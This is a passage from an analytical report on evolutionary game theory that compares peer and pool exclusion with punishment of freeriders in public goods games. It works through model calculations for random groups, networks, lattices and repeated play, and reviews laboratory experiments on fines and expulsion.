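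Excluders lead because they can restore cooperation after it collapses. Sanctioners sometimes give way to cooperators by chance, and defectors then replace the cooperators. At a cost of 0.4, a lone excluder among defectors makes a profit and takes over, while a lone punisher fails. If players can't opt out of the game, every recovery from defection therefore begins with excluders. Punishers still dominate a third of the time because the population can drift from excluders to punishers once the defectors have gone.

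With the option to stay out, nonparticipants can also replace defectors, and cooperators, excluders and punishers are then equally likely to replace the nonparticipants. By my calculation, four out of five collapses now end with excluders dominant and one with punishers dominant. This reduces the ratio from 2:1 to 1.5:1.

These shares describe a very long run. Without the option to stay out, a population of peer excluders survives about 150 random switches on average before another type replaces it. If one switch occurs per million updates, each of the 100 players has had about 1.5 million chances to change strategy by then. A real group that starts with excluders or punishers would probably keep them for as long as anyone observed it.

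### When both meet the same freeriders

Because random switches are rare, peer excluders and peer punishers almost never face defectors together in this model. If defectors appeared more often, the two sanctions would compete more directly. In a group with no other excluder, an excluder gains 0.6 for each defector removed, while a punisher in the same position gains nothing from a fine. If both sanctions cost the same, excluders therefore earn more on average whenever defectors are present, regardless of the size of the fine.

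Punishers can catch up if fining is cheaper than excluding. In a large population where excluders have a share z, excluders earn more than punishers only if

(rc/n)(1 − z)^(n − 2) > e − γ,

where e is the cost of excluding a defector and γ is the cost of fining one. This is the earlier condition for excluders to earn more than cooperators, with the difference between the two costs in place of the cost of excluding. If excluding costs 0.4 and fining costs 0.03, excluders gain on punishers only while they make up less than about 15 per cent of the population. Above that, most groups already have an excluder, and punishers share the benefit at less expense.

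### Peer and pool sanctions

Pool sanctioners do worse than peer sanctioners because they pay the fee even when everyone contributes. They then earn 1.6 while cooperators earn 2, so cooperators quickly replace them. When the two pool sanctions compete and people can stay out of the game, cooperators dominate the population more than a third of the time, longer than either kind of sanctioner. Pool excluders do much better than pool punishers because only excluders can enter a population of defectors directly.

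Adding pool sanctions to the contest between peer excluders and peer punishers helps the punishers. The ratio of peer excluders to peer punishers falls from 2:1 to 1.5:1 when players must take part in the game, and from 1.5:1 to 4:3 when they can stay out. Pool excluders now end some of the periods of defection. Cooperators, peer excluders and peer punishers then all earn more than the pool excluders and are equally likely to replace them. Peer punishers can therefore enter populations in which they could not have ended defection themselves.

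*Social exclusion in finite populations* (Li, Cong, Wu and Wang, 2015) also compared peer and pool exclusion, in a model where players switch strategy at random and make mistakes in their decisions. According to the summary in *Indirect exclusion can promote cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022), the 2015 study found that peer exclusion can do better than pool exclusion when the cost of exclusion is low. This makes sense if mistakes keep producing defectors. A peer excluder who pays 0.4 per defector spends less than a pool excluder who pays a fee of 0.4 only if there is on average less than one defector among the four co-players. At 0.1 per defector, the peer excluder spends less unless all four co-players defect.

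When random switches are rare, though, peer excluders can profit from pool excluders even if peer exclusion is expensive. Suppose peer exclusion costs 0.8 per defector, so that a lone peer excluder loses money among defectors, and the pool fee is still 0.4. If players can't stay out of the game, the same method shows peer excluders prevailing about 95 per cent of the time. Pool excluders displace the defectors, and then peer excluders, who don't pay the fee, displace the pool excluders.

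### Sanctioning people who do not sanction

The results change when the sanctions also apply to second-order freeriders. Excluders then shut out everyone who does not pay for exclusion, including punishers, and punishers fine everyone who does not pay for punishment, including excluders. Under strong selection, the population then consists of excluders all of the time, whether the contest is between peer sanctions or between pool sanctions.

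The reason is that pool excluders keep what the people they exclude have already contributed. A lone pool excluder in a group with four cooperators shuts out all four and keeps the whole pool of 15. After paying the contribution and the fee, the excluder earns 13.6, while cooperators in other groups earn 2. In a group with four pool punishers, the excluder also pays four fines of 0.4 and still earns 12.

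This is a questionable description of a sanction. A club that expels members for not helping to guard the door would usually have to return their fees or stop collecting them. If excluded members got their money back, a pool excluder among four pool punishers would earn 0, compared with the punishers' usual 1.6, and could not displace them. The complete victory of exclusion in this version therefore depends on excluded members not getting their money back.

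The second-order excluders that Sasaki and Uchida found redundant acted only if the group contained defectors, so they could not take anyone's contribution when nobody defected.

Sanctioning second-order freeriders reverses the ranking of peer and pool excluders, and the population then consists of pool excluders all of the time. Pool excluders exclude peer excluders, who have not paid the fee, but peer excluders don't exclude them, so the rules give pool excluders an advantage. Pool excluders also win when all four sanctions compete.

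Liu and colleagues report one exception. Punishers won when second-order sanctions were combined with very severe fines. They attribute this to excluders' payoffs becoming negative, but excluders lose their advantage before that happens. A lone pool excluder gains 12 by taking the whole pool of 15 instead of a fifth of it, but the four punishers in the group each fine it. The excluder therefore falls behind once each fine is more than 3, the value of one contribution after multiplication. For peer sanctions the threshold is 2.6, because the excluder also pays 0.4 for each person removed.

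Above these limits, users of either sanction can resist displacement by a few users of the other. At a fine of 3.2, pool excluders would have to make up about 64 per cent of a large population to displace pool punishers. Liu and colleagues play down such cases on the grounds that severe punishers are unattractive partners. That may be true, but the model doesn't let people choose partners, and its excluders take five people's contributions without any loss of reputation.

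### A cost that excluders cannot recover

The main runs set the cost of peer exclusion at 0.4, below the limit of 0.5 at which a lone excluder can still displace defectors. This choice matters a great deal because peer excluders' lead comes from that ability. Liu and colleagues state that peer exclusion keeps its advantage at higher costs too, but their method gives a different result under the strongest selection and without second-order sanctions.

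When excluding a defector costs 0.8 and players can opt out of the game, only nonparticipants can displace defectors. Excluders and punishers are then equally likely to replace the nonparticipants, and each dominates the population about 48 per cent of the time. If players can't opt out, neither excluders nor punishers can displace defectors, who dominate almost all of the time.

Under the strongest selection, changing the fine has no such effect because only the order of the payoffs matters. With any fine between about 0.11 and 50, a lone punisher earns less than the defectors and a lone defector earns less than the punishers, so the ratio stays at 2 to 1. This is good evidence that peer excluders hold up against heavier fines when people reliably copy success, but it provides little evidence about what happens when they don't.

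One of the published checks on the fine is also hard to interpret. In the main text, β is the fine and γ is the punisher's cost, but the supplement's payoff formulas for peer punishment swap them. This makes no difference when both are 0.4, but in the check that raises β to 0.7, the formulas as printed raise the punisher's cost and leave the fine unchanged.

### When people copy success only weakly

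Punishers can do better than excluders when selection is weak, provided that punishment is efficient or exclusion is expensive. This result from *Rationality alters the rank between peer punishment and social exclusion* holds whether or not players can stay out of the game.

The payoffs in the 2017 model allow us to say how efficient punishment has to be. When copying is almost random, luck can carry the population through any mixture of sanctioners and defectors, including mixtures in which the sanctioners are losing. A strategy's long-run share then depends on its average lead over defectors across all mixtures. In the five-player game, this lead is about 2 − 2e for excluders and 2β − 2γ − 0.4 for punishers. Punishers therefore do better when

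β + e − γ > 1.2.

For punishers to lead under weak selection when both sanctions cost 0.4, the fine must exceed 1.2, three times the cost of imposing it. If the fine and the cost of fining are both 0.4, the cost of excluding must exceed 1.2. In the main runs of the 2017 model, the left-hand side of the condition for punishers to lead is only 0.4, so excluders lead there under weak selection too.

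Liu and colleagues say that without second-order sanctions, their conclusions hold even for fines more than eight times the cost of punishing. The next table gives the shares I calculated for a fine of 3.2, exactly eight times the cost, with peer sanctions and no option to stay out. Cooperators and defectors make up the rest.

| Strength of selection (κ) | Peer punishers | Peer excluders |
|---|---|---|
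| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 28% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 36% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 45% |
| No limit | 33% | 65% |

Heavy fines help punishers once they are common, but a few punishers have to survive until then. They can survive that long by chance at κ = 0.01, but do so less often at κ = 0.1. Excluders, who earn more than defectors from the start, then overtake punishers.

It is hard to say which of these rows is most like a human group. Selection may be weak, because people don't always see what others earn and they copy for reasons other than money. But with κ = 0.01 and a payoff gap of 1, people copy the more successful player 50.2 per cent of the time. That gap is as large as a player's whole contribution, and I doubt that people are so indifferent to it, so I would give more weight to the lower rows.

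### How a new strategy appears

The 2017 model also favours excluders by assuming that a player who switches at random is equally likely to pick any other strategy, so a defector can become an excluder in one step. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, questioned this assumption in models of finite populations. They re-examined two standard results, including one on costly punishment in a public goods game, and found less cooperation under other reasonable patterns of switching.

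They did not study exclusion, but the problem could arise there too. Suppose defectors must become cooperators before they can start to exclude. A lone cooperator among defectors earns less than they do and soon disappears. If people cannot stay out of the game and random switches of strategy are extremely rare, the population never leaves defection under the strongest selection, however little exclusion reduces the excluder's payoff. More frequent switching would help, because a cooperator might become an excluder before disappearing.

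### Defectors who exclude contributors

In the models so far, only contributors could exclude others. Defectors could also shut out the contributors and share the pool among themselves, which is known as antisocial exclusion. For example, in a group with four cooperators, a lone antisocial excluder who pays a fee of 0.4 keeps a pool of 12 and earns 11.6, while the cooperators each lose their contribution.

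Antisocial excluders stop profiting once the cooperators are gone, because there is nothing left to take. If they pay a fixed fee, they now earn −0.4 each, and defectors, who earn 0, replace them. Prosocial pool excluders can then displace the defectors as before.

We can estimate the effect of antisocial exclusion with the 2017 model's method, assuming that participation is compulsory and that prosocial and antisocial excluders in the same group exclude each other. Under the strongest selection and without antisocial exclusion, cooperators, defectors and prosocial pool excluders each dominate the population a third of the time. When antisocial pool excluders are added, the cooperators' share falls to a sixth, antisocial excluders take the other sixth, and prosocial excluders keep their third. If prosocial excluders also exclude cooperators, they dominate all of the time.

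Antisocial peer excluders are a bigger problem. They pay only when there are contributors to exclude, so in a population without contributors they earn the same as ordinary defectors. Prosocial excluders cannot displace them, because a lone contributor among them is shut out of the pool. The antisocial excluders therefore remain until ordinary defectors replace them by chance. At a cost of 0.4 per person excluded, they dominate a population of 100 for a third of the time and reduce the share of prosocial peer excluders from 98 to 66 per cent.

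Ordinary defectors thus undermine antisocial excluders much as cooperators undermine punishers, and this leaves the group open to prosocial excluders.

*Antisocial peer exclusion does not eliminate the effectiveness of prosocial peer exclusion* (2024) models players who interact in a structured population instead of meeting at random. Antisocial exclusion suppressed cooperation there, but prosocial exclusion could still sustain it unless excluding others reduced the excluder's payoff only slightly. The strategies often replaced one another in cycles, for example among defectors and the two kinds of excluder, or among all four strategies.

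The exception for cheap exclusion contrasts with the models without antisocial exclusion, where a low cost lets prosocial excluders spread from a single user. Making exclusion cheaper for everyone also makes it cheaper for defectors to exclude contributors. To benefit from a low cost, a group may therefore have to restrict who can exclude, for instance to members who have contributed.

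## What changes when people interact with neighbours or in repeated rounds?

Nearly all the groups discussed so far formed at random and met once. Neighbours and colleagues meet repeatedly and tend to copy each other. On a network of neighbours, punishment can spread from a few players if fines are heavy enough, which it cannot do in a large population with random groups. Excluders can also bear higher costs on such a network. In repeated games, excluders have more time to recover the cost of excluding, but freeriders keep whatever they took before anyone stopped them.

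### Neighbours who resemble each other

In a typical network model, each person has a fixed set of neighbours and organises one public goods game with them. Someone with four neighbours therefore plays in five groups of five, the one they organise and the four their neighbours organise. People add up their payoffs from all five games, compare the total with a neighbour's, and sometimes copy that neighbour.

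Whenever someone copies a neighbour, the two end up with the same strategy. Clusters therefore form even if payoffs have almost no influence on whom people copy. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, derive how strong this effect is when everyone has k neighbours. If a strategy has a share x of the population, the chance that a given neighbour of one of its users also uses it is

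(x(k − 2) + 1)/(k − 1).

If everyone has four neighbours and punishers make up a fraction x of the population, an average of (2x + 1)/3 of a punisher's neighbours are also punishers. When 1 per cent of the population are punishers, this is about 34 per cent. However rare punishers become, each has on average at least 1.33 other punishers among its four neighbours.

Clustering alone is not enough to sustain cooperation in this model. Cooperators still need a multiplier above the group size, as in random groups, because they share the benefit of their contributions with the neighbours they compete with. If a sanction works differently on the network than in random groups, the difference therefore comes from the sanction itself.

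On a network, the defectors whom a lone punisher fines include everyone who might copy the punisher. In the five-player example, a lone punisher who pays 0.03 per fine loses 0.52 in each of five games, or 2.6 in total. Each neighbour shares two of those games with the punisher. The neighbour receives 0.6 and pays the fine β in each, and so earns 1.2 − 2β. If the fine is above 1.9, the neighbours earn less than the punisher and are likely to copy it.

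### A large enough fine

Because punishers also have other punishers nearby, the fine does not have to be as high as 1.9. According to Wang and colleagues, punishers displace defectors from any starting share if the fine exceeds

β* = (n/3)(σ + (n − 1)γ) − γ,

where n is the group size, σ the net cost of contributing and γ the cost of imposing a fine. This is about 0.84 in the example, or 0.67 if fining is free. If each fine costs the punisher 0.4, the critical fine is 2.93. Above the critical fine, defectors lose their basin of attraction, and the population ends up with only punishers and cooperators.

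Wang and colleagues call punishment a "double-edged sword" because a mild fine works less well on a network than in random groups. They did not study perfect exclusion from a divided good, but the same method can be applied to it. The table shows the minimal frequencies for both sanctions in the five-player game, with a cost of 0.03 per fine.

| Sanction | Random groups | Four fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|
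| Fine of 0.15 | 72% | 82% |
| Fine of 0.23 | 50% | 50% |
| Fine of 0.5 | 24.5% | 13.6% |
| Fine of 1 | 12.6% | none |
| Exclusion at 0.55 per defector | 9% | none |
| Exclusion at 0.8 | 37.5% | 32% |
| Exclusion at 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Exclusion at 2 | 75% | 86% |
| Exclusion at 4 | 87.5% | defectors always win |

For both exclusion and punishment, the network lowers the minimum share of sanctioners needed for the sanction to spread if that share would be below 50 per cent in random groups, and raises it if it would be above 50 per cent. This is because sanctioners and defectors compete mainly along the borders between their clusters, where they meet in roughly equal numbers, so sanctioners spread there if they need to be less than half of the population and retreat if they need to be more.

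Moving from random groups to a network raises the highest cost at which a few excluders can spread only from 0.5 to 0.59 per defector. The network makes a bigger difference to punishers, who could not spread from small numbers at any fine in random groups. Perfect exclusion always protected excluders in random groups once they were common, but on the network even common excluders lose if excluding costs more than about 3.3 per defector, because defectors compete directly with the excluders who are paying to remove them.

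These calculations assume an infinite population in which payoffs barely affect copying. They also assume that a person's neighbours are not neighbours of each other, although in real social networks people's friends often know each other. Wang and colleagues note that triangles of mutual neighbours seem to make no difference under this copying rule when there are two strategies, but they do not settle the general case.

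Simulations in which people copy success more reliably give broadly similar results. Defectors die out if fines are heavy and cost punishers little to impose. With moderate fines and costs, punishers can still win if a small cluster of them survives after the cooperators have gone, which is more likely in a larger population.

For pool punishment, Wang and colleagues assume that a defector pays a single fine if at least one co-player is a pool punisher. With a fee of 0.4, the critical fine in the five-player game is 2. Above that, a few pool punishers can displace defectors, but cooperators then displace the punishers and defectors displace the cooperators, so the network makes the population cycle instead of staying stuck in defection.

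### Why cooperators can lose to punishers

Peer punishers can even displace cooperators when the two types live in separate clusters. Szolnoki and Chen describe earlier simulations in which defectors surrounded clusters of each type. If punishing took little enough from their own payoffs, punishers held off the defectors better than cooperators did and gradually took over the cooperators' territory.

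This is possible because a cooperator far from any punisher does not benefit from punishment. The process works only if defectors separate the cooperators from the punishers and the multiplier is high enough for clusters of cooperators to survive.

### Excluders on a square lattice

Szolnoki and Chen simulated exclusion on a square lattice, a grid on which each player has four neighbours. When a neighbour's total payoff was higher by 1, players copied that neighbour 88 per cent of the time. The multiplier in the main runs was 3.8. Cooperators survive on this lattice without any sanctions once the multiplier reaches 3.744, so the lattice was already giving them some help.

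When only excluders and defectors were present, excluders won on large lattices if the exclusion cost was below 6.749. That is the cost of excluding all four other members of a group, or about 1.69 per defector. With random groups and the same multiplier, a few excluders can displace defectors only if the cost is below 0.7 per defector, or 2.8 on Szolnoki and Chen's scale. At 1.69 per defector, excluders in random groups would have to start as about 58 per cent of the population.

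Most of the difference comes from how many defectors an excluder has to remove. An excluder earns 2.8 per game before the cost of excluding, or 14 from all five games. A lone excluder has to remove four defectors in each game, 20 in total, and breaks even at a cost of 0.7 per defector. An excluder at the corner of a square block of excluders has to remove 12 in total and breaks even at 1.17. An excluder on a long straight border with defectors has to remove only seven and breaks even at 2. The limit in the simulations is lower than 2, probably because people sometimes copy a less successful neighbour, which makes the border uneven.

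### Excluders with cooperators in front

Excluders can bear an even higher cost if there are cooperators around. In simulations that started with all four strategies, punishing was so costly that the punishers died out. Defectors disappeared when the cost of excluding was below 9.442, or 2.36 per defector. At somewhat higher costs, defectors, cooperators and excluders coexisted, and at still higher costs the excluders died out.

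This is surprising because cooperators are second-order freeriders, who in random groups tend to weaken those who pay for sanctions. On the lattice, cooperators can protect excluders by standing between them and the defectors. If the cost is 2.36 per defector and the border is straight, the payoffs from all five games are as follows.

| Arrangement | Contributor at the border | Defector at the border |
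|---|---|---|
| Excluders only | −2.5 | 0 |
| Cooperators only | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| A row of cooperators with excluders behind them | 11.0 | 2.3 |

An excluder at the border has to remove seven defectors, and the cost leaves it with a lower payoff than theirs. With a row of cooperators in front, it has to remove only one, in the game organised by the cooperator directly ahead, and earns 11.6. These removals also help the cooperators, who outearn the defectors by a much wider margin than they would without excluders behind them. The cooperators then take over the defectors' territory.

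Excluders cannot stay behind a front of cooperators when groups form at random, because a defector is equally likely to meet any contributor. The arrangement also depends on people copying only their immediate neighbours, as they do on the lattice. If a defector copied the excluder behind the front instead of the cooperator next to it, the excluder would lose its position.

Punishers can take the cooperators' place at the front. When Szolnoki and Chen set a low cost for punishing and kept the multiplier at 3.8, excluders could bear almost twice the cost they could bear alone.

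### Two sanctions that fail separately

With a multiplier of 2, cooperators cannot survive on the lattice without help. Szolnoki and Chen set the exclusion cost at 0.6 per defector, more than twice the limit of 0.25 for a few excluders in random groups. Each fine was 0.15 and cost the punisher 0.0025. In random groups, that fine would be too small to protect even an established population of punishers.

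Defectors took over when they faced cooperators and punishers, and also when they faced cooperators and excluders. In both cases, this took about 100 chances per player to change strategy. When punishers and excluders were both present, cooperators soon died out, but mixed clusters of punishers and excluders survived and slowly spread. After about 4,000 chances per player, no defectors were left.

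Punishers needed excluders among them to stop the defectors. Some defectors entered an area of only punishers and spread until they reached punishers mixed with excluders. When an excluder shuts out a defector, a neighbouring punisher gains much as a cooperator would, because the defector no longer takes a share of the pool. The fine and the very low cost of punishing help punishers survive at a multiplier where cooperators cannot.

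Szolnoki and Chen showed the separate failures on a 100 by 100 lattice. Excluders do better on larger lattices, so this is weak evidence that they would always fail alone at this cost. The comparison at a multiplier of 3.8 is stronger, because Szolnoki and Chen checked the limit for excluders alone against the movement of long straight borders.

The alliance also won on a lattice of 6,000 by 6,000, at a slightly higher exclusion cost, so its success does not depend on a small lattice. On a random network of a million people, it won with a multiplier of only 1.44, although the exclusion cost was lower, at 0.24 per defector. It took over much faster on the random network because the links connect distant parts of the population.

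### Why small lattices mislead

Excluders can spread only if their island is large enough. The edge of a small island curves sharply, so the excluders there have to remove more defectors than those on a straight border. A small island therefore shrinks and disappears at an exclusion cost that would let a large one expand.

A large island is less likely to form by chance on a small lattice. At a cost of about 1.54 per defector, excluders and defectors were equally likely to win on a 60 by 60 lattice (3,600 players), but excluders always won on lattices larger than 200 by 200 (40,000 players). A researcher who simulated only the small lattice could therefore wrongly conclude that exclusion is also unreliable in large populations at that cost.

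The starting arrangement matters too. If players start with random strategies, defectors at first eliminate most contributors, leaving only a few isolated groups. When Szolnoki and Chen started some runs with each strategy in large patches, the results approached those for very large lattices much sooner.

They treat these differences as a source of error in simulations, which is right if the aim is to find the limit for a very large population. But a village of 3,600 people may resemble the small lattice more closely. Its members could make success more likely by starting with excluders grouped in one well-organised neighbourhood rather than scattered across the village.

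Quan and colleagues found that taking turns to exclude was also better than acting all at once in structured populations.

### Deciding who may join

When people meet repeatedly, a group can use their past behaviour to keep freeriders out before the game begins. *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) modelled this with public reputations. In each period, 100 people were divided at random into groups of about five candidates. A person's reputation rose by one point after contributing, fell by one after freeriding, and stayed the same after sitting out. After ten periods, people tended to copy those with the highest total payoffs, and all reputations returned to zero.

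Everyone had their own standard for the lowest acceptable reputation. The groups combined these standards in different ways:

- Under unanimous admission, candidates had to satisfy the strictest member.
- Under single-vote admission, satisfying the most lenient member was enough.
- Other groups used the average or the median standard.

Excluding someone had no cost, and excluded players received nothing. Cooperation evolved from a population of defectors under both unanimous admission and the average standard if contributions were productive enough. It did not evolve under single-vote admission, because one lenient member could let every freerider in.

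When admission must be unanimous, each member has a veto, much like a perfect excluder in Sasaki and Uchida's model. Unlike exclusion in that model, using the veto costs nothing, so nobody has an incentive to leave excluding to others.

Exclusion before play cannot stop freeriders the first time they play, because everyone starts with a reputation of zero. A group that accepts that reputation admits freeriders along with everyone else, and a stricter group has no members. Cooperation therefore did better when there were more periods before reputations were reset.

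Nakamaru and Yokoyama also tested a rule under which candidates decided whether to join a group after looking at the others' reputations. This rule never sustained cooperation on its own, because defectors would join any group with a contributor in it and nobody could turn them away.

They contrast this with earlier models in which the option to stay out did help cooperation. However, they kept the multiplier below 2 and gave nonparticipants an income of 0. They acknowledge that an earlier model of voluntary participation also predicted that nonparticipants rather than cooperators would take over at multipliers below 2. The simulations show that choosing a group by reputation is not enough under these conditions, but do not contradict the result of Hauert and colleagues, who used a multiplier of 3 and a positive income for nonparticipants.

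Groups have a reason to be strict about admission when members could default after receiving a benefit. In a rotating savings association, members pay into a fund at every meeting and take turns receiving all of it, so someone who has already had their turn can gain by leaving. In 2013, Nakamaru and a coworker interviewed a woman on the Japanese island of Sado who belonged to such an association with seven or eight others. She said newcomers needed every member's agreement.

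### How late exclusion can come

A group that cannot identify freeriders in advance has to exclude them during the game. In the 2022 model by Liu and colleagues, excluders remove defectors in a particular round. The defectors stay out for the rest of the game but keep what they have already received.

The main examples use the same five-player game as the rest of this report, repeated for ten rounds on average. Excluders pay 0.1 once for monitoring and 0.4 once for each defector they remove. A defector among four excluders earns 2.4 in every round before it is excluded. In a group without defectors, excluders each earn 19.9 over the whole game.

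| Round in which exclusion happens | What a defector among four excluders keeps | Highest cost per defector at which a lone excluder profits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.98 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 2.58 |
| 8 | 16.8 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 19.2 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 21.6 | none |

The last column follows from the payoff formulas of Liu and colleagues. With a cost of 0.4, a single excluder can displace defectors if exclusion happens by the eighth round. If it happens in the ninth, excluders need to make up about 56 per cent of the starting population, assuming everyone else is a defector. By the tenth round, exclusion is too late to protect even an established population of excluders, because a defector has already earned more than an excluder earns in the whole game.

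Repeated play helps excluders considerably, because they pay once to remove a defector and then benefit in every remaining round. In a single-round game with the same monitoring cost, exclusion is profitable for a lone excluder only if it costs at most 0.475 per defector. In the ten-round game, exclusion can be profitable at a higher cost than that even if it is delayed until the eighth round. Each round of delay reduces a lone excluder's payoff by 2.4.

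When cooperators are also present, excluding freeriders by the eighth round leads to the kind of cycle that monitoring costs cause in a single-round game. In the published calculations, defectors take over if exclusion happens in the ninth round. In finite populations where players occasionally switch strategies at random, a short delay in exclusion slightly increased the share of cooperators, but a longer delay reduced it.

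The deadline of eight rounds assumes that every game lasts exactly ten rounds, which is only the average. In the model as described, each round is followed by another with a probability of 90 per cent, so some games end before anyone has been excluded and others continue long after the tenth round. If payoffs take this into account, and excluders pay to remove defectors only in games that last long enough, a lone excluder still makes a profit when exclusion happens as late as round 17, though earlier exclusion is better.

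Liu and colleagues suggest studying temporary exclusion, such as a driving ban after which the driver can take the test again. Their formulas allow a simple estimate of its effect. In a game of exactly ten rounds, shutting defectors out of the first three and then readmitting them has the same effect on payoffs as excluding them from the last three. A few excluders could therefore spread with a three-round ban, while a two-round ban would protect excluders only once they were common. The estimate assumes that readmitted defectors go on freeriding and that nobody excludes them again.

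### Choosing partners instead of removing defectors

A group can also exclude freeriders by not inviting them back. In *Indirect exclusion can promote cooperation in repeated group interactions*, one randomly chosen member organises the game after the first round and tries to select only those who contributed. The organiser selects each cooperator with probability p and each defector with probability 1 − p. Organising costs nothing, so there are no second-order freeriders, but a defector who becomes the organiser always stays in the group.

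A few cooperators can spread among defectors if

(T − 1)(r − 1)(1 + (n − 1)p) > n − r,

where T is the average number of rounds. This is a simplified form of the condition in the paper. In the five-player game with two rounds, it holds whenever p is above zero. As with Sasaki and Uchida's lone excluder, this assumes that one person can run the project alone, because a lone cooperator who gets selected usually has no other contributors to work with.

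Eliminating defectors is harder than starting cooperation. In the five-player game, if the organiser is right with probability p = 0.6, cooperators and defectors coexist however many rounds there are. At p = 0.8, cooperators take over even in a two-round game. According to the published formulas, the boundary between these outcomes in very long games is at about p = 0.62. An organiser who is right only slightly more than half the time therefore lets cooperation start, but some defectors remain.

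The boundary of 62 per cent is probably too high. According to the paper, the selected players share the pool, but its formulas divide the pool as if every cooperator from the first round were still there, so part of it goes to no one whenever the organiser overlooks a cooperator. If the selected players, including any defector selected by mistake, share the whole pool, the boundary falls to about 44 per cent.

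### Exclusion beyond one group

Exclusion can also extend beyond a single group. A shop might ban a shoplifter only from its own premises, or shops across a town might enforce the ban together. Xiaofeng Wang and Matjaž Perc modelled the second kind in 2022 and called it "global exclusion". According to AIP's *Excluding selfish people results in more overall cooperation* (2022), local exclusion works only within a small group, whereas global exclusion works between groups in which at least one excluder is always present. In Wang and Perc's model, cooperation could emerge even when it was rare, and defectors, cooperators and global excluders displaced one another in a cycle.

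AIP concludes that global exclusion avoids both first-order and second-order freeriding. The claim about second-order freeriding is doubtful because, in the cycle, cooperators who leave exclusion to the excluders can replace them.

With local exclusion, excluders can keep up with cooperators only because some cooperators end up in groups without an excluder. If global exclusion means that excluders protect all groups, cooperators no longer have this disadvantage, while excluders still have to pay. Wider exclusion would then protect more people from defectors, but it would also make it easier to rely on others to exclude them.

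## What happens when people in experiments can expel or fine freeriders?

In most of the models so far, freeriders keep freeriding whatever others do to them, but people in experiments contribute more, often from the first round, when they know the group can fine or expel them. Fines often cost a group as much as it gains from them. Expulsion has raised average earnings in several experiments, even counting the expelled members, though not when the whole group paid heavily for the right to expel.

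### Fines raise contributions more reliably than earnings

In a widely cited experiment on fines, reported in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), 112 students in Zurich played in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed earned every group member 0.4 tokens, a multiplier of 1.6. Some students stayed in the same group for ten rounds, while others joined a new group every round. All played ten rounds with fines and ten without.

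In the rounds with fines, members saw what the others had contributed and could assign them penalty points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. Two points cost the punisher 2 tokens, and further points became steadily more expensive. The table shows average contributions as a share of the 20 tokens, calculated from Fehr and Gächter's longer working paper (1999).

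| Average contribution | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round, all rounds | 19% | 58% |
| New group every round, last round | 10% | 62% |
| Same group, all rounds | 38% | 85% |
| Same group, last round | 16% | 91% |

Enough of the students paid to fine others in the last round, or to fine strangers they would almost certainly not meet again, to make the threat believable. People who care only about money would never do this. The students fined freeriders more heavily the further their contributions fell below the group's average, but they also fined some members who had contributed more than the average.

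Suppose three members contribute all 20 tokens and the fourth contributes none. The group then earns 116 tokens, of which the freerider gets 44. If each contributor assigns two points, the freerider loses 26.4 tokens and the contributors pay 6 in total. That leaves the group with 83.6, barely more than the 80 it would have if nobody had contributed. If the freerider contributes everything from then on, the group earns 12 more tokens per round and needs three rounds to recover the cost of the fines.

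*Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, 2020) concludes from earlier research that fines often bring a clear gain in earnings only towards the end of a game, or in long games.

In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested fines under a much wider range of conditions. They recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game, including group size (2 to 20 members), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and the cost of a fine. Groups played 180 versions of the game, each with and without fines.

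In the first 160 versions, fines raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent. But they lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 on Alsobay and colleagues' scale, where a group scores 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes everything. In the other 20 versions, which several groups played, the average score fell only from 0.72 to 0.68, and the statistical evidence for a fall was borderline.

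The effect of fines varied widely across those 20 versions, from lowering the score from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst case to raising it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. Whether members could communicate predicted the effect of fines better than any other feature. The benefit of a longer game also depended on communication, so fines do not always help in long games. Alsobay and colleagues did not let any group expel a member, so their results give a baseline for fines but no comparison with exclusion.

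### Expulsion from a group of 16

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) ran what they believed to be the first experiment on expulsion from a public goods game. 128 Brown University students played in groups of 16. Each student received 10 tokens in each of 15 rounds, and each token contributed earned every group member 0.2 tokens.

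After every round but the last, members saw a list of contributions and could vote to expel as many people as they liked. Anyone who received votes from at least half the group had to leave. Expelled members spent the remaining rounds in a second group, where they played the same game with only 5 tokens per round and no voting. Each vote cost the voter a quarter of a token, but only if the person was expelled.

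Four of the eight groups first played 15 rounds without expulsion. Their contributions fell from 67 per cent in the first round to 31 per cent in the third and 8 per cent in the last. The same students then played with expulsion. They contributed 83 per cent in the first round, and those who remained were contributing 98 per cent by round 12. The other four groups played with expulsion twice. In their second game, every remaining member contributed everything in rounds 10 to 13.

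The four groups that had started without expulsion expelled an average of 4.5 members each. The other groups expelled 2.25 on average in their first game and 1.25 in their second. Expelled members earned far less than the rest. Even so, average earnings across all 16 members were higher in each of the 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four without it.

Unlike in Sasaki and Uchida's model, this gain did not come from larger shares. Each contribution paid every member the same amount regardless of group size, so expelling a contributor made the others poorer. If all 16 members contributed everything, each would earn 32 tokens per round. If three were expelled, the other 13 could earn at most 26.

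Expulsion raised average earnings because it led the other members to contribute more. If thirteen members contribute fully and earn 26 tokens each, and three expelled members earn 5 each, the average is about 22. A full group of 16 would have to contribute 55 per cent of its tokens to match that, but the groups without expulsion contributed less than 20 per cent in each of the last seven rounds.

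Most expelled members had contributed something in the round before the vote, just over 6 tokens on average. If they had stayed and kept contributing this much, every other member would have gained 1.2 tokens per round. The 15 who remained could make up for the loss if each contributed only 0.6 tokens more.

Votes also served as warnings, since members who received some votes, but too few to be expelled, tended to contribute more in the next round. Members were selective, voting against nobody on 73 per cent of occasions. When a group expelled anyone, it was always the lowest contributor, sometimes together with the next lowest. A few people voted against high contributors but never got enough support to expel them.

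In Sasaki and Uchida's model, only contributors can exclude others, but in this experiment people who contributed less on average cast more votes against low contributors.

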